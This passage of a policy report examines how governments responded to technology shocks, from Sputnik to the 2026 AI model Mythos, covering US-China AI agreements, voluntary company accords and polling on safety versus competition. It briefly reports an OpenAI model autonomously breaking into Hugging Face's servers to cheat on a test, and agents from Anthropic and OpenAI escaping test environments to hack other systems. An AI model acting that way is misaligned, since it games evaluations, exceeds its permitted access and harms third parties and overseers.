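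The order also covers only hacking ability, not the help a model might give to someone making a biological weapon or the risk that people lose control of it. The White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models, saying that doing so would harm free speech and innovation. Biden's order, which Trump had revoked, required developers of very large models to report their safety tests. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The new order replaces only part of Biden's, and it is voluntary.

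By September the government had a framework for reviewing models but had not published it. On 9 September a group of organisations asked Trump to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The test results were also to be classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many developers give access to their models, for how long, or what they change afterwards.

Rivalry delayed the order by twelve days and probably helped to cut the maximum period of access by two-thirds, but it did not block the testing programme. It may have helped to block compulsory testing, which some officials wanted. However, the evidence for that comes from anonymous sources, and Sacks and others also opposed compulsory rules for reasons unrelated to China. The episode gives some support to the boldest version of the claim, that a race stops governments from creating safety bodies or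 leads them to weaken existing ones, but much less than if Trump had never signed the order.

### A model that hacked another company

The alarm over Mythos was about what someone might do with it. In July, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. According to Hajdari, it did so autonomously. This was an incident rather than a capability shock, because a company had suffered an actual break-in that nobody had ordered.

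More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading laboratories then signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the industry. Appealing to the government makes sense because it can slow every American company at once. But it cannot impose limits on Chinese companies, and Hajdari saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down.

Both governments were competing openly that month. On 17 July Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding members that include Russia but no major Western democracy. The day before, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had sent American diplomats a cable telling them to promote American AI products and to describe other countries' attempts to build their own systems from scratch as a waste of money.

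In September laboratory leaders took up the idea of slowing down. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. One obstacle, apart from anything China did, was American antitrust law, which limits what rivals may agree on. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety.

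Trump was not persuaded that AI needed to be slowed down. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a news report republished by ChinaTechNews, reports that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Yet later in September his administration reached AI safety agreements with both China and the companies.

### An agreement with China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Chinese side called the exchanges candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit, from 23 to 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

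*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), another ChinaTechNews article, quotes the two governments' published statements side by side, and their wording is nearly identical. The Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", because Trump dislikes the usual term. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing expected it "in November".

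The incident channel is the clearest case in 2026 of rivals cooperating because of a shared danger. If an American model hacks a Chinese bank without being told to, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. Both countries would be safer if an American official could quickly explain what had happened. This is worthwhile even if neither country trusts the other much or slows down at all. The United States shared safety devices for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union for a similar reason. In the same week, the American and Chinese militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, so the channel was part of a wider effort to avoid dangerous misunderstandings.

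But the agreement was modest. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers the AI measures in three sentences, which neither define an incident nor set a date for opening the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

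Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a less established source, reports that the two still agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Both reports could be accurate if the guardrails are general, non-binding principles. It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue, a meeting of officials who know the subject, also took place in November as planned.

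According to BigGo Finance, the United States also tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. The two governments were therefore cooperating on accidents while competing over capability. They can do both because a communication channel doesn't weaken either side's position in the race, whereas a limit on how fast they may develop AI would require both to give something up. Trump and Xi have announced no such limit.

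### The companies' promises

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Despite its name, the accord covers AI in general, not only systems far more capable than people. Microsoft, which had agreed to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

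The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg, who in May reportedly had reservations about government vetting, spoke at the White House about the need for public confidence in AI, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026). He may have found auditors hired by his own company easier to accept than government vetting.

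The Accord had no deadlines at first, but early in December the companies agreed on some with a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

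The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so the companies can meet every deadline of their own before anyone has examined a model. The companies also write their own minimum standards, so an auditor may end up checking whether a company keeps rules that are too weak. Still, the dates make these promises easier to check than those in the Bletchley Declaration, since outsiders can see in January whether a company has named an auditor.

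The autumn measures were meant to prevent something different from the June order. After Mythos, officials worried mainly about hackers and wanted defenders to have the best models first. The measures that followed the break-in at Hugging Face dealt with the behaviour of the models themselves, with teams inside the companies to watch them and a channel to Beijing for when something goes wrong. This suggests that the capability shock from Mythos led to the testing programme, and that the break-in, an actual incident, had more to do with the monitoring teams and the channel.

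The evidence for that division is mostly timing and subject matter. Trump also published the Accord five weeks before an election, and a promise of safety from well-known companies required little of him. The summit with Xi would have taken place even without an incident. And the administration still made nothing compulsory for developers, despite a real break-in and calls for government action from more than a thousand industry employees.

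The European Union could respond differently because it already had binding rules for general-purpose models. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

### What the companies have to do

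| Measure | Who must obey |
|---|---|
| Stronger defences for government computers, under the June order | Federal agencies |
| Access to models before release, under the June order | Nobody; developers take part if they wish |
| Dialogue and incident channel with China | The two governments have agreed to them, with no penalty for failing to act |
| Safety teams and auditors, under the Accord | Nobody; the six companies have promised |
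| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | Chipmakers and other exporters |
| European rules for general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the European Union |

The US government has thus used binding law to hold back its rival's AI and voluntary promises to make American AI safer. American developers must still obey ordinary criminal law and state AI laws, though the administration has been trying to limit the state laws. The June order directed prosecutors to prioritise cases of hacking with AI, but it created no new offence.

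Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws.

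The proposals differ in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is what Sacks feared a voluntary review would turn into. The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model harms other people through actions nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

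Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer judged after the election that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

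## Who decides that a shock is a race, and does the public agree?

Technology executives were telling Washington about an AI race with China years before ChatGPT, so the idea was already familiar when the later shocks came. Politicians, military officials and research institutes promoted it too. Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but when pollsters asked voters to choose between keeping the lead and stricter rules, a majority chose the rules.

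### An argument ready in advance

In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China since 2017. In a Transformer article that draws heavily on the study, Lu compares what executives said in hearings, advertisements and submissions to the government with the policies and contracts they wanted at the time.

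According to Lu, the American fear of losing the race began with China's AI plan of July 2017. The next year Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The senators were worried about what companies did with people's data, a problem that didn't depend on competition with China. Zuckerberg answered this danger frame with a rivalry frame, warning that if America restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors.

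Other executives wanted public money. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. But the Pentagon had its own reasons to worry about China, so the lobbying may not explain the increase.

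Companies and officials are often hard to separate in this history. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, but Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. In 2021 the commission recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Schmidt later led a privately funded organisation with similar aims.

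Opponents of SB 1047, California's 2024 bill to require safety tests for powerful models, made the same argument at the state level. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, notes that they also relied widely on ordinary economic arguments about innovation. It is therefore hard to tell how much the warnings about China contributed to the bill's defeat. In the magazine's view, such warnings work best in national politics, where lobbyists can make regulation look unpatriotic.

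By 2025 companies were citing the race to support requests that had little to do with security. OpenAI's submission for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for the text and images that developers use to train models. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Looser copyright rules would save OpenAI money whether or not that warning was correct.

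Politicians of both parties also made the argument. Lawfare quotes Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, as saying that if America fell behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Congress's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, finds "AI nationalism" throughout them. This is the belief that American companies do necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. One speaker wanted action on AI but warned against adopting China's regulations. China could thus serve both as an example of too much regulation and as a competitor that might gain from American rules.

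This history is good evidence of who used the race argument and what they wanted from it, but weaker evidence that the argument changed what officials did, because Lu does not compare these campaigns with similar ones that left China out. A financial interest also does not show that somebody is insincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner stood to gain if people believed the forecast in his 2024 essay on beating China to AGI, but he also bet on it. Soon after publishing the essay, he started a hedge fund that invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund had reached $45 billion before what Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026) calls its "spectacular implosion" in July 2026.

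The study's authors take part in this debate too. Ó hÉigeartaigh has warned about race rhetoric since his 2018 paper with Stephen Cave, and he argues for cooperation with China. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also supports the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. But it has not funded only one side. By Lu's own account, it also gave OpenAI $30 million and supported CSET and RAND, two institutes that helped shape Biden's policy of staying ahead of China.

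### Is China running the same race?

Few people in this debate deny that the United States and China compete. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes China as America's principal competitor, with state support, leading technology companies, a large scientific workforce and an enormous home market. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Dmitri Alperovitch predicts that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably "win" the 21st century. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute adds that Chinese developers have taken American advances through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. He says people used to put China's best models about seven months behind America's.

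A gap of a few months can support either side. People who think a short lead could be decisive conclude that America must not delay. The oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, thinks that AI is "first-past-the-post" for the two leading countries. But it finds that open models have repeatedly caught up with the best ones within months. If that continues, whoever comes first will not lead alone for long, unless the lead has irreversible effects in the meantime. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, doubts that it would. One of its writers expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if an American one builds superintelligence, much as other countries followed America in building the atomic bomb.

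People disagree more sharply over whether the Chinese government is trying to build AGI first. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that it is not, and say they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They write that most of the government's influential advisers doubt AGI is close, and that its leaders have not made AGI a national target. The "AI Plus" policy is meant to get businesses to use AI, which the leadership hopes will move the economy away from cheap exports. A resolution that Xi Jinping helped draft in 2024 also proposed a system for overseeing AI security.

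Lu found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI Plus policy. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China does mention "general artificial intelligence", but says only that it will explore "development paths" for it. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and sounds less dramatic than the English one. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger chatbots will lead to AGI and think it would need a body that can act in the physical world.

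Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, named DeepSeek and Alibaba when he testified to a House committee in April 2026. But he thought the government and most of the industry were running "several different AI races", such as the one to make models more efficient. A company could reach AGI without a national programme, as American companies are trying to do, and Beijing could then take over the result.

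The documents are therefore fairly good evidence of what Beijing is funding, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if AGI seemed close. Most also predate the events of summer 2026. Rendall and colleagues still doubted in October that China was racing, while Trump was proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Whether China is trying to build AGI matters more for Biden's policy than for Trump's. Some of Biden's officials feared that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance, so their case for urgency was weaker if China was not trying to build it. Trump's officials mostly want the world to use American technology, and China is competing in that race by promoting open models that anyone can download and build on.

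### One race, opposite policies

The Biden administration treated the rivalry as a reason to keep advanced chips from China. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the policy partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by controlling the hardware it needs. Researchers worried about AI safety developed it to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022 the focus narrowed to China, which might misuse AI or reach AGI first. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, linked advanced computing to national security in an autumn 2022 speech, and sweeping export controls followed that October.

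If Triolo is right, a proposal from people worried about the technology itself became a way to hold back one country. He firmly criticizes the controls, which he thinks have cost chip companies enormous sums and made an international safety regime harder to build. He also insists that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. Many supporters of the controls would reply that Beijing could make a civilian company share its models with the army.

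Trump's administration still treated the technology as a race, but it reversed its policy on selling chips to China. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier controls. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reported in October that the administration had decided to let the sales resume, which annoyed national security experts in Washington. On 9 December Trump also allowed sales of the better H200 chip in return for a 25 percent fee, according to Fortune (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren was among those who accused him of selling out national security.

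Both sides of the debate over selling AI chips to China said their policy would help America win. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the sales "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted limits on the most advanced chips but wanted other countries to build on American technology. AMD and Nvidia earn money from selling chips abroad, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them. The companies' interests thus predict their positions better than their belief in a race does.

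### Making safety part of winning

Some people have tried to use the rivalry to argue for safety. Mark Kennedy, who directs an institute that studies strategic competition, gave a speech at Harvard in April 2025 on why trust would "define the digital future". *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* (Kennedy, 2025) contrasts American technology with China's, where the law makes companies share sensitive information with the state. On this argument, America gains customers and allies by being the supplier they can trust.

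But this kind of trust depends largely on who owns a product. An American chatbot could keep its users' data from every government and still help a user make a biological weapon. Trust supports the case for a safety body only if customers abroad also care about testing and would pay more or wait longer for a model that has passed it. Kennedy's argument gives a government a reason to offer such a model, but it is not evidence that customers would choose it.

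Anthropic made a more specific proposal in its submission for Trump's AI Action Plan, which asked for government testing for national security risks and strict export controls, according to Triolo. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described an alliance of democracies that would develop AI quickly, deny rivals the best chips and offer other countries the benefits if they joined. In 2017, however, he had warned that the race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

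Anthropic's approach gives even officials who care only about China a reason to accept a safety body. It also favours some kinds of safety work over others. A government worried about its enemies will want to know whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, but has less reason to study bias or chatbots' effects on children. Britain made a similar choice when it turned its safety institute into a security institute.

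The argument can also make safety work seem unnecessary. In spring 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. If leading the world is a form of safety, a government can claim to have made people safer without testing anything. Yet Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the June order on testing powerful models signed.

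### How pollsters ask the question

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) cover how much Americans care about being ahead in AI. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes Change Research polls that made voters choose between competitiveness and regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compare safety with innovation without mentioning a rival.

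| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 Americans, spring 2025 | The importance of American world leadership in developing and using AI, from 0 to 10 | 37% answered 10; 72% answered 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 American adults, June 2026 | How important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
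| Change Research | 2,299 registered voters, March 2025 | Stricter rules at home, even if American companies became less competitive globally | A majority preferred stricter rules |
| Change Research | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority preferred stricter rules |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 14,239 people in seven countries, December 2025 | Pairs of invented proposals, some for innovation and some for safety | People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal for safety |

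RAND described its result as a "resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans think AI is a contest the country must win. In its survey, 72 percent chose 6 or more. Pew's figure of 43 percent is lower mostly because it excludes people who called leadership "somewhat important". Including them raises Pew's figure to 77 percent.

RAND and Pew do not report asking people what they would give up for an American lead. Someone can rate American leadership 10 out of 10 and still want the government to test every powerful model. Many people in Change Research's polls held both views. In its March 2025 poll, a majority wanted America to keep its lead and slow China's progress, and a majority also preferred stricter rules even at a cost to American companies.

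The Change Research poll found majority support for stricter rules in both parties two months after DeepSeek's R1 had shaken the stock market, when fear of Chinese competition should have been fresh. This preference for rules is hard to attribute to Claude Mythos, which caused alarm only a year after the poll. In 2026 Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but more of them still favoured it than opposed it when the question mentioned China.

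These results have weaknesses. Swartz reports majorities without giving their size, so the majorities may be narrow. The 2026 question described losing the lead as a possibility. More people might choose speed if they thought strict rules would certainly put China ahead, or that a Chinese lead would threaten their own safety.

Americans wanted rules for AI even though few thought their country was winning. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was, although the best American models were slightly ahead. This impression may predate DeepSeek. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed Americans in 2018, 52 percent rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46 percent said the same of their own country's. Each person rated only one country, so the comparison with Pew's question is rough.

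Views also differ by party and age. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important. So did 56 percent of people aged 65 or over and 26 percent of those under 30. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. It concluded that this worry comes from general attitudes to China rather than from fears about AI.

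Lundgren and Tallberg tested preferences with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal aimed for either safety or innovation and put either the government or companies in charge, at either the national or the international level. Safety had about four times as much influence on people's choices as either of the other features. People preferred safety whether the proposals were about AI at work, in policing or in war.

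The United States was among the countries where people preferred safety most strongly. In China the preference was too small for the researchers to rule out chance. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international rules, as happens with trade. Rivalry may therefore affect whether people want national or international regulation more than it affects whether they want safety.

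### What happens when people hear about a race

Polls can show what people prefer, but an experiment is needed to show whether a message changes it. Zhang and Dafoe ran the closest one to a test of race rhetoric, which they describe in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then received one of three messages:

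- A senior security official said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking said that people should use AI for the good of all, in an article that also warned of catastrophic war.

They then judged two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, through steps such as joint research or common safety standards, even if America lost some advantages.

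On average, people agreed weakly with both cooperation and more military investment. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, so support for one policy was almost unrelated to support for the other. Only 29 percent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment, but the correlation implies that supporters of cooperation were hardly less keen on investment than other people.

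The message about staying ahead of China had no clear effect. Only Musk's warning about the risk of war did, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. People who read it were also more likely to see investment and cooperation as alternatives to each other. Hawking's message also mentioned the risk of war but had no clear effect, so it is unclear whether that risk, the speaker or the exact wording made the difference.

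The experiment cannot show what the race frame does by itself, because everyone read about an arms race before answering. The message about staying ahead may have added little to what they had already read. The experiment also took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released, when few people had used a system that resembled today's AI.

A larger experiment in September 2023, with 3,335 American Democrats and Republicans, did include people who had read nothing about a threat. Some participants read a summary of intelligence reports saying that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidising its companies, and had become the top threat to American technological competitiveness. The researchers varied whether the warning came from Biden's administration, Trump's administration or nonpartisan experts.

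The warning increased support for military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, cuts in trade, and financial help for American companies in strategic industries. All 24 estimates, covering four policies, three sources and two parties, pointed towards more support. Yet the warning did not significantly change how threatening people thought China was. It may have reminded them of a threat they already believed in and made them more willing to act on it.

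Evidence from Italy is similar. In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, researchers gave half of the participants in a survey there a news article about what an invasion could mean for Italy's security. Those who read it were less willing to cut military spending to reduce the country's debt. Their support for military spending was also higher by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), a modest change for a single article. After the invasion, the researchers surveyed the people who had not read the article again and found that they too had become more supportive of military spending.

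Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, concludes from research in Britain, Taiwan and Israel that people accept higher economic costs when their country faces a hostile competitor in technology. Together with the Italian and American experiments, this finding makes it plausible that presenting a technology shock as a rivalry increases public support for an acceleration body.

None of these experiments presented AI as a race and then asked whether the government should weaken a safety body. Being willing to pay for speed is different from being willing to give up testing, and people may want both speed and testing. Researchers could test this directly by showing one group a rival's breakthrough and another an equally impressive breakthrough at home, then asking both groups about research funding and inspectors' powers.

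### Voters, officials and companies

Voters did not turn against regulation before politicians did, as they should have if the rivalry frame had weakened safety by changing public opinion. Change Research found a majority for stricter rules in March 2025, after Trump had already revoked Biden's safety order. The Senate later rejected the ban on state AI laws almost unanimously, although the ban's supporters had invoked the race with China.

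That vote also suggests that the race frame doesn't always persuade politicians. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research institute New America, told Lu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Her claim may be more accurate for decisions that a few people make without a vote. For instance, David Sacks phoned Trump with a warning about China shortly before Trump called off his testing order in May 2026.

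People with close ties to the industry often help decide whether a shock is a race. Among Trump's advisers, David Sacks had invested in several AI companies, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm, and Michael Kratsios had been a manager at Scale AI. Biden's advisers tended to come from the commission and institutes that had warned about China since at least 2021. Policymakers in both administrations already accepted that there was a race, so a company did not have to win over the public for them to listen.

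Lundgren and Tallberg's results suggest another reason for the gap between policy and opinion. Elites, defined as highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than other people did. Most senior officials and executives belong to this group, though the experiment did not look at them separately.

Companies have also tried to persuade voters. Meta has set up two political fundraising groups, and its American Edge Project paid for advertisements about the race on Facebook and television. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen's firm launched another group, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI. It also promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The money gives politicians a reason to listen to the companies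 even if the advertisements do not change many minds.

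## Does the framing set the direction, or does something else?

Governments founded safety bodies most readily after ChatGPT and Mythos, the two shocks that officials were most inclined to see as dangerous. But these two also differed from the other shocks because American companies caused them. Politics, existing plans and the technology itself could also explain what governments built.

### Six shocks side by side

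| Shock | Who caused it | Dominant frame | Visible danger | Government in office | Acceleration bodies | Safety bodies | Years observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | Soviet Union | Rivalry | A rocket that could carry a warhead | Eisenhower | ARPA, NASA, education act | Halt in nuclear tests; Project Vela | 2 |
| Fifth Generation, 1981 | Japan | Rivalry | None | Reagan; Thatcher in Britain | Strategic Computing, Alvey, ESPRIT | None | 3 |
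| AlphaGo, 2016 | DeepMind, in London | Rivalry | Hardly any | Xi | AI plan of 2017 | Targets for regulation in the same plan | 2 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | OpenAI, in the US | Danger in London; both in Washington | False and offensive answers | Sunak; Biden | British supercomputing | British and US institutes; European and Chinese rules | 2 |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | A Chinese company | Rivalry | Weak safeguards | Trump | Genesis Mission; InvestAI in Europe | No new ones; existing institutes tested more foreign models | Almost 2 |
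| Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic, in the US | Danger, with rivalry close behind | Skill at hacking | Trump | None so far | Voluntary testing programme | Two-thirds |

Responses to the Fifth Generation have to be counted over a longer period than responses to the other shocks. Strategic Computing was approved two years and two months after Japan's announcement, and the British and European programmes started in 1984, so a strict two-year limit would exclude every government acceleration body that followed. Only eight months have passed since Mythos, and such a body may still follow.

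Governments set up acceleration bodies after five of the six shocks. The exception was Mythos, which fits the claim because Mythos was one of the two shocks framed as a danger. But even if framing made no difference, a single exception would fall on one of those two shocks a third of the time. Whether governments set up safety bodies varies more across the shocks, so it is a better test of the claim.

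### What else could explain the pattern?

A government may be calmer about a shock from its own industry. This fits the American cases well, because Soviet, Japanese and Chinese shocks led Washington mainly to spend on speed, while American ones led to testing. It fits Britain's response to ChatGPT badly, because the product was foreign and the government still founded a testing institute. Since America is Britain's ally, the explanation could be revised to depend on whether the shock came from a rival, but that is most of what a rivalry frame consists of. The inventor's nationality would then help explain why officials chose the frame, but it would not replace the frame as an explanation. China's chatbot rules fit neither version, because they followed a shock from China's main rival. Beijing's wish to control speech explains them better.

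Another possibility is that governments respond to whatever danger the technology shows. Sputnik fits this explanation poorly. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) recounts that the labour leader Walter Reuther called the launch "a bloodless Pearl Harbor". None of the other shocks suggested such a plain threat to people's lives, yet the largest institutions created in response were for catching up. DeepSeek also fits poorly, because its models were far easier to misuse than American ones, but no government founded a safety body because of them. The DeepSeek case is less decisive, however, because the testing institutes already existed by 2025.

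The party in office explains the US response to DeepSeek better than the framing does, since Trump had chosen his course before the markets noticed R1. But it explains the response to Mythos badly, because the same president signed an order for a testing programme less than a year and a half later. Politics may still have mattered, since elections were near and AI was unpopular, but the order did not follow from a position his party already held. Sunak also changed his taskforce's purpose without a change of government. Kraus describes a shift in the opposite direction by Jared Polis, the governor of Colorado, who signed one of the main state AI laws in 2024 and was supporting a federal moratorium on such laws a year later.

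NATO also changed course. In 2023 it began work on a certification standard for AI, but in its 2025 plan for adopting new technologies it wrote of the need to "win the technology adoption race" and accepted some procedural risks as part of moving fast. This is unusually direct evidence of race language and tolerance for risk appearing together. However, it does not show whether the framing or party politics caused the change, because NATO's most powerful member had just changed its government.

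Perhaps safety bodies just take longer to appear, as they did after Sputnik. ARPA appeared after four months, the halt in nuclear testing after thirteen, Vela after twenty-three, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency after almost four years. Mythos is the clearest exception, since Trump signed the testing order about two months after the model was announced. The British institute is another exception. It opened eleven months after ChatGPT's release, less than half the time Strategic Computing took to win approval.

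Binding law can take longer than money or voluntary agreements, and the delay seems to depend on how much opposition a law meets and who has to agree to it. The European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until almost four years after ChatGPT's release. But Congress passed the law creating NASA within ten months of Sputnik, and China's chatbot rules took effect within nine months of ChatGPT's release. Studying only a short period after a shock therefore misses some safety measures, especially in democracies, but this cannot explain the whole pattern.

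### Ready plans and open windows

The remaining explanation, that governments build whatever somebody has already planned, has the most research behind it. It comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied American federal policy in the 1980s. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) summarizes the central point that politicians' attention jumps quickly from issue to issue, while a workable plan for major change takes years or decades to develop. By the time people are paying attention, it is too late to start designing one. Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the short period when a problem, a feasible plan and a political motive come together. Policy entrepreneurs, as he called them, prepare a plan in advance and wait for a window to open.

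Strategic Computing clearly fits the explanation that existing plans set the direction. Robert Kahn had his reasons for the programme before Japan's announcement, and the alarm about Japan helped him get the money. The British institute fits worst, because the plan ready in April 2023 was for national capability. Even there, the taskforce and its money already existed when Sunak changed its purpose.

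Ready plans are better at explaining what governments build than why they favor speed or safety. After Sputnik, Eisenhower had proposals for missiles and space flight as well as an old proposal for a test ban, and somebody still had to choose among them. Cairney distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more evidence can reduce, from ambiguity, where people can reasonably understand a problem in several ways and evidence does not settle which is right. People settle it through framing. The frame and the ready plans are then parts of one explanation, because the frame makes some of the plans look relevant.

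A policy window does not open automatically, either. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews the research since Kingdon and cites Thomas Birkland's finding that a dramatic event may change nothing unless organised groups are ready to use it. The event's causes and harms also need to be clear. In the early 1980s, critics of military computing were organised but had no plan for a regulator. By 2023, researchers who were worried about AI had both organisations and proposals.

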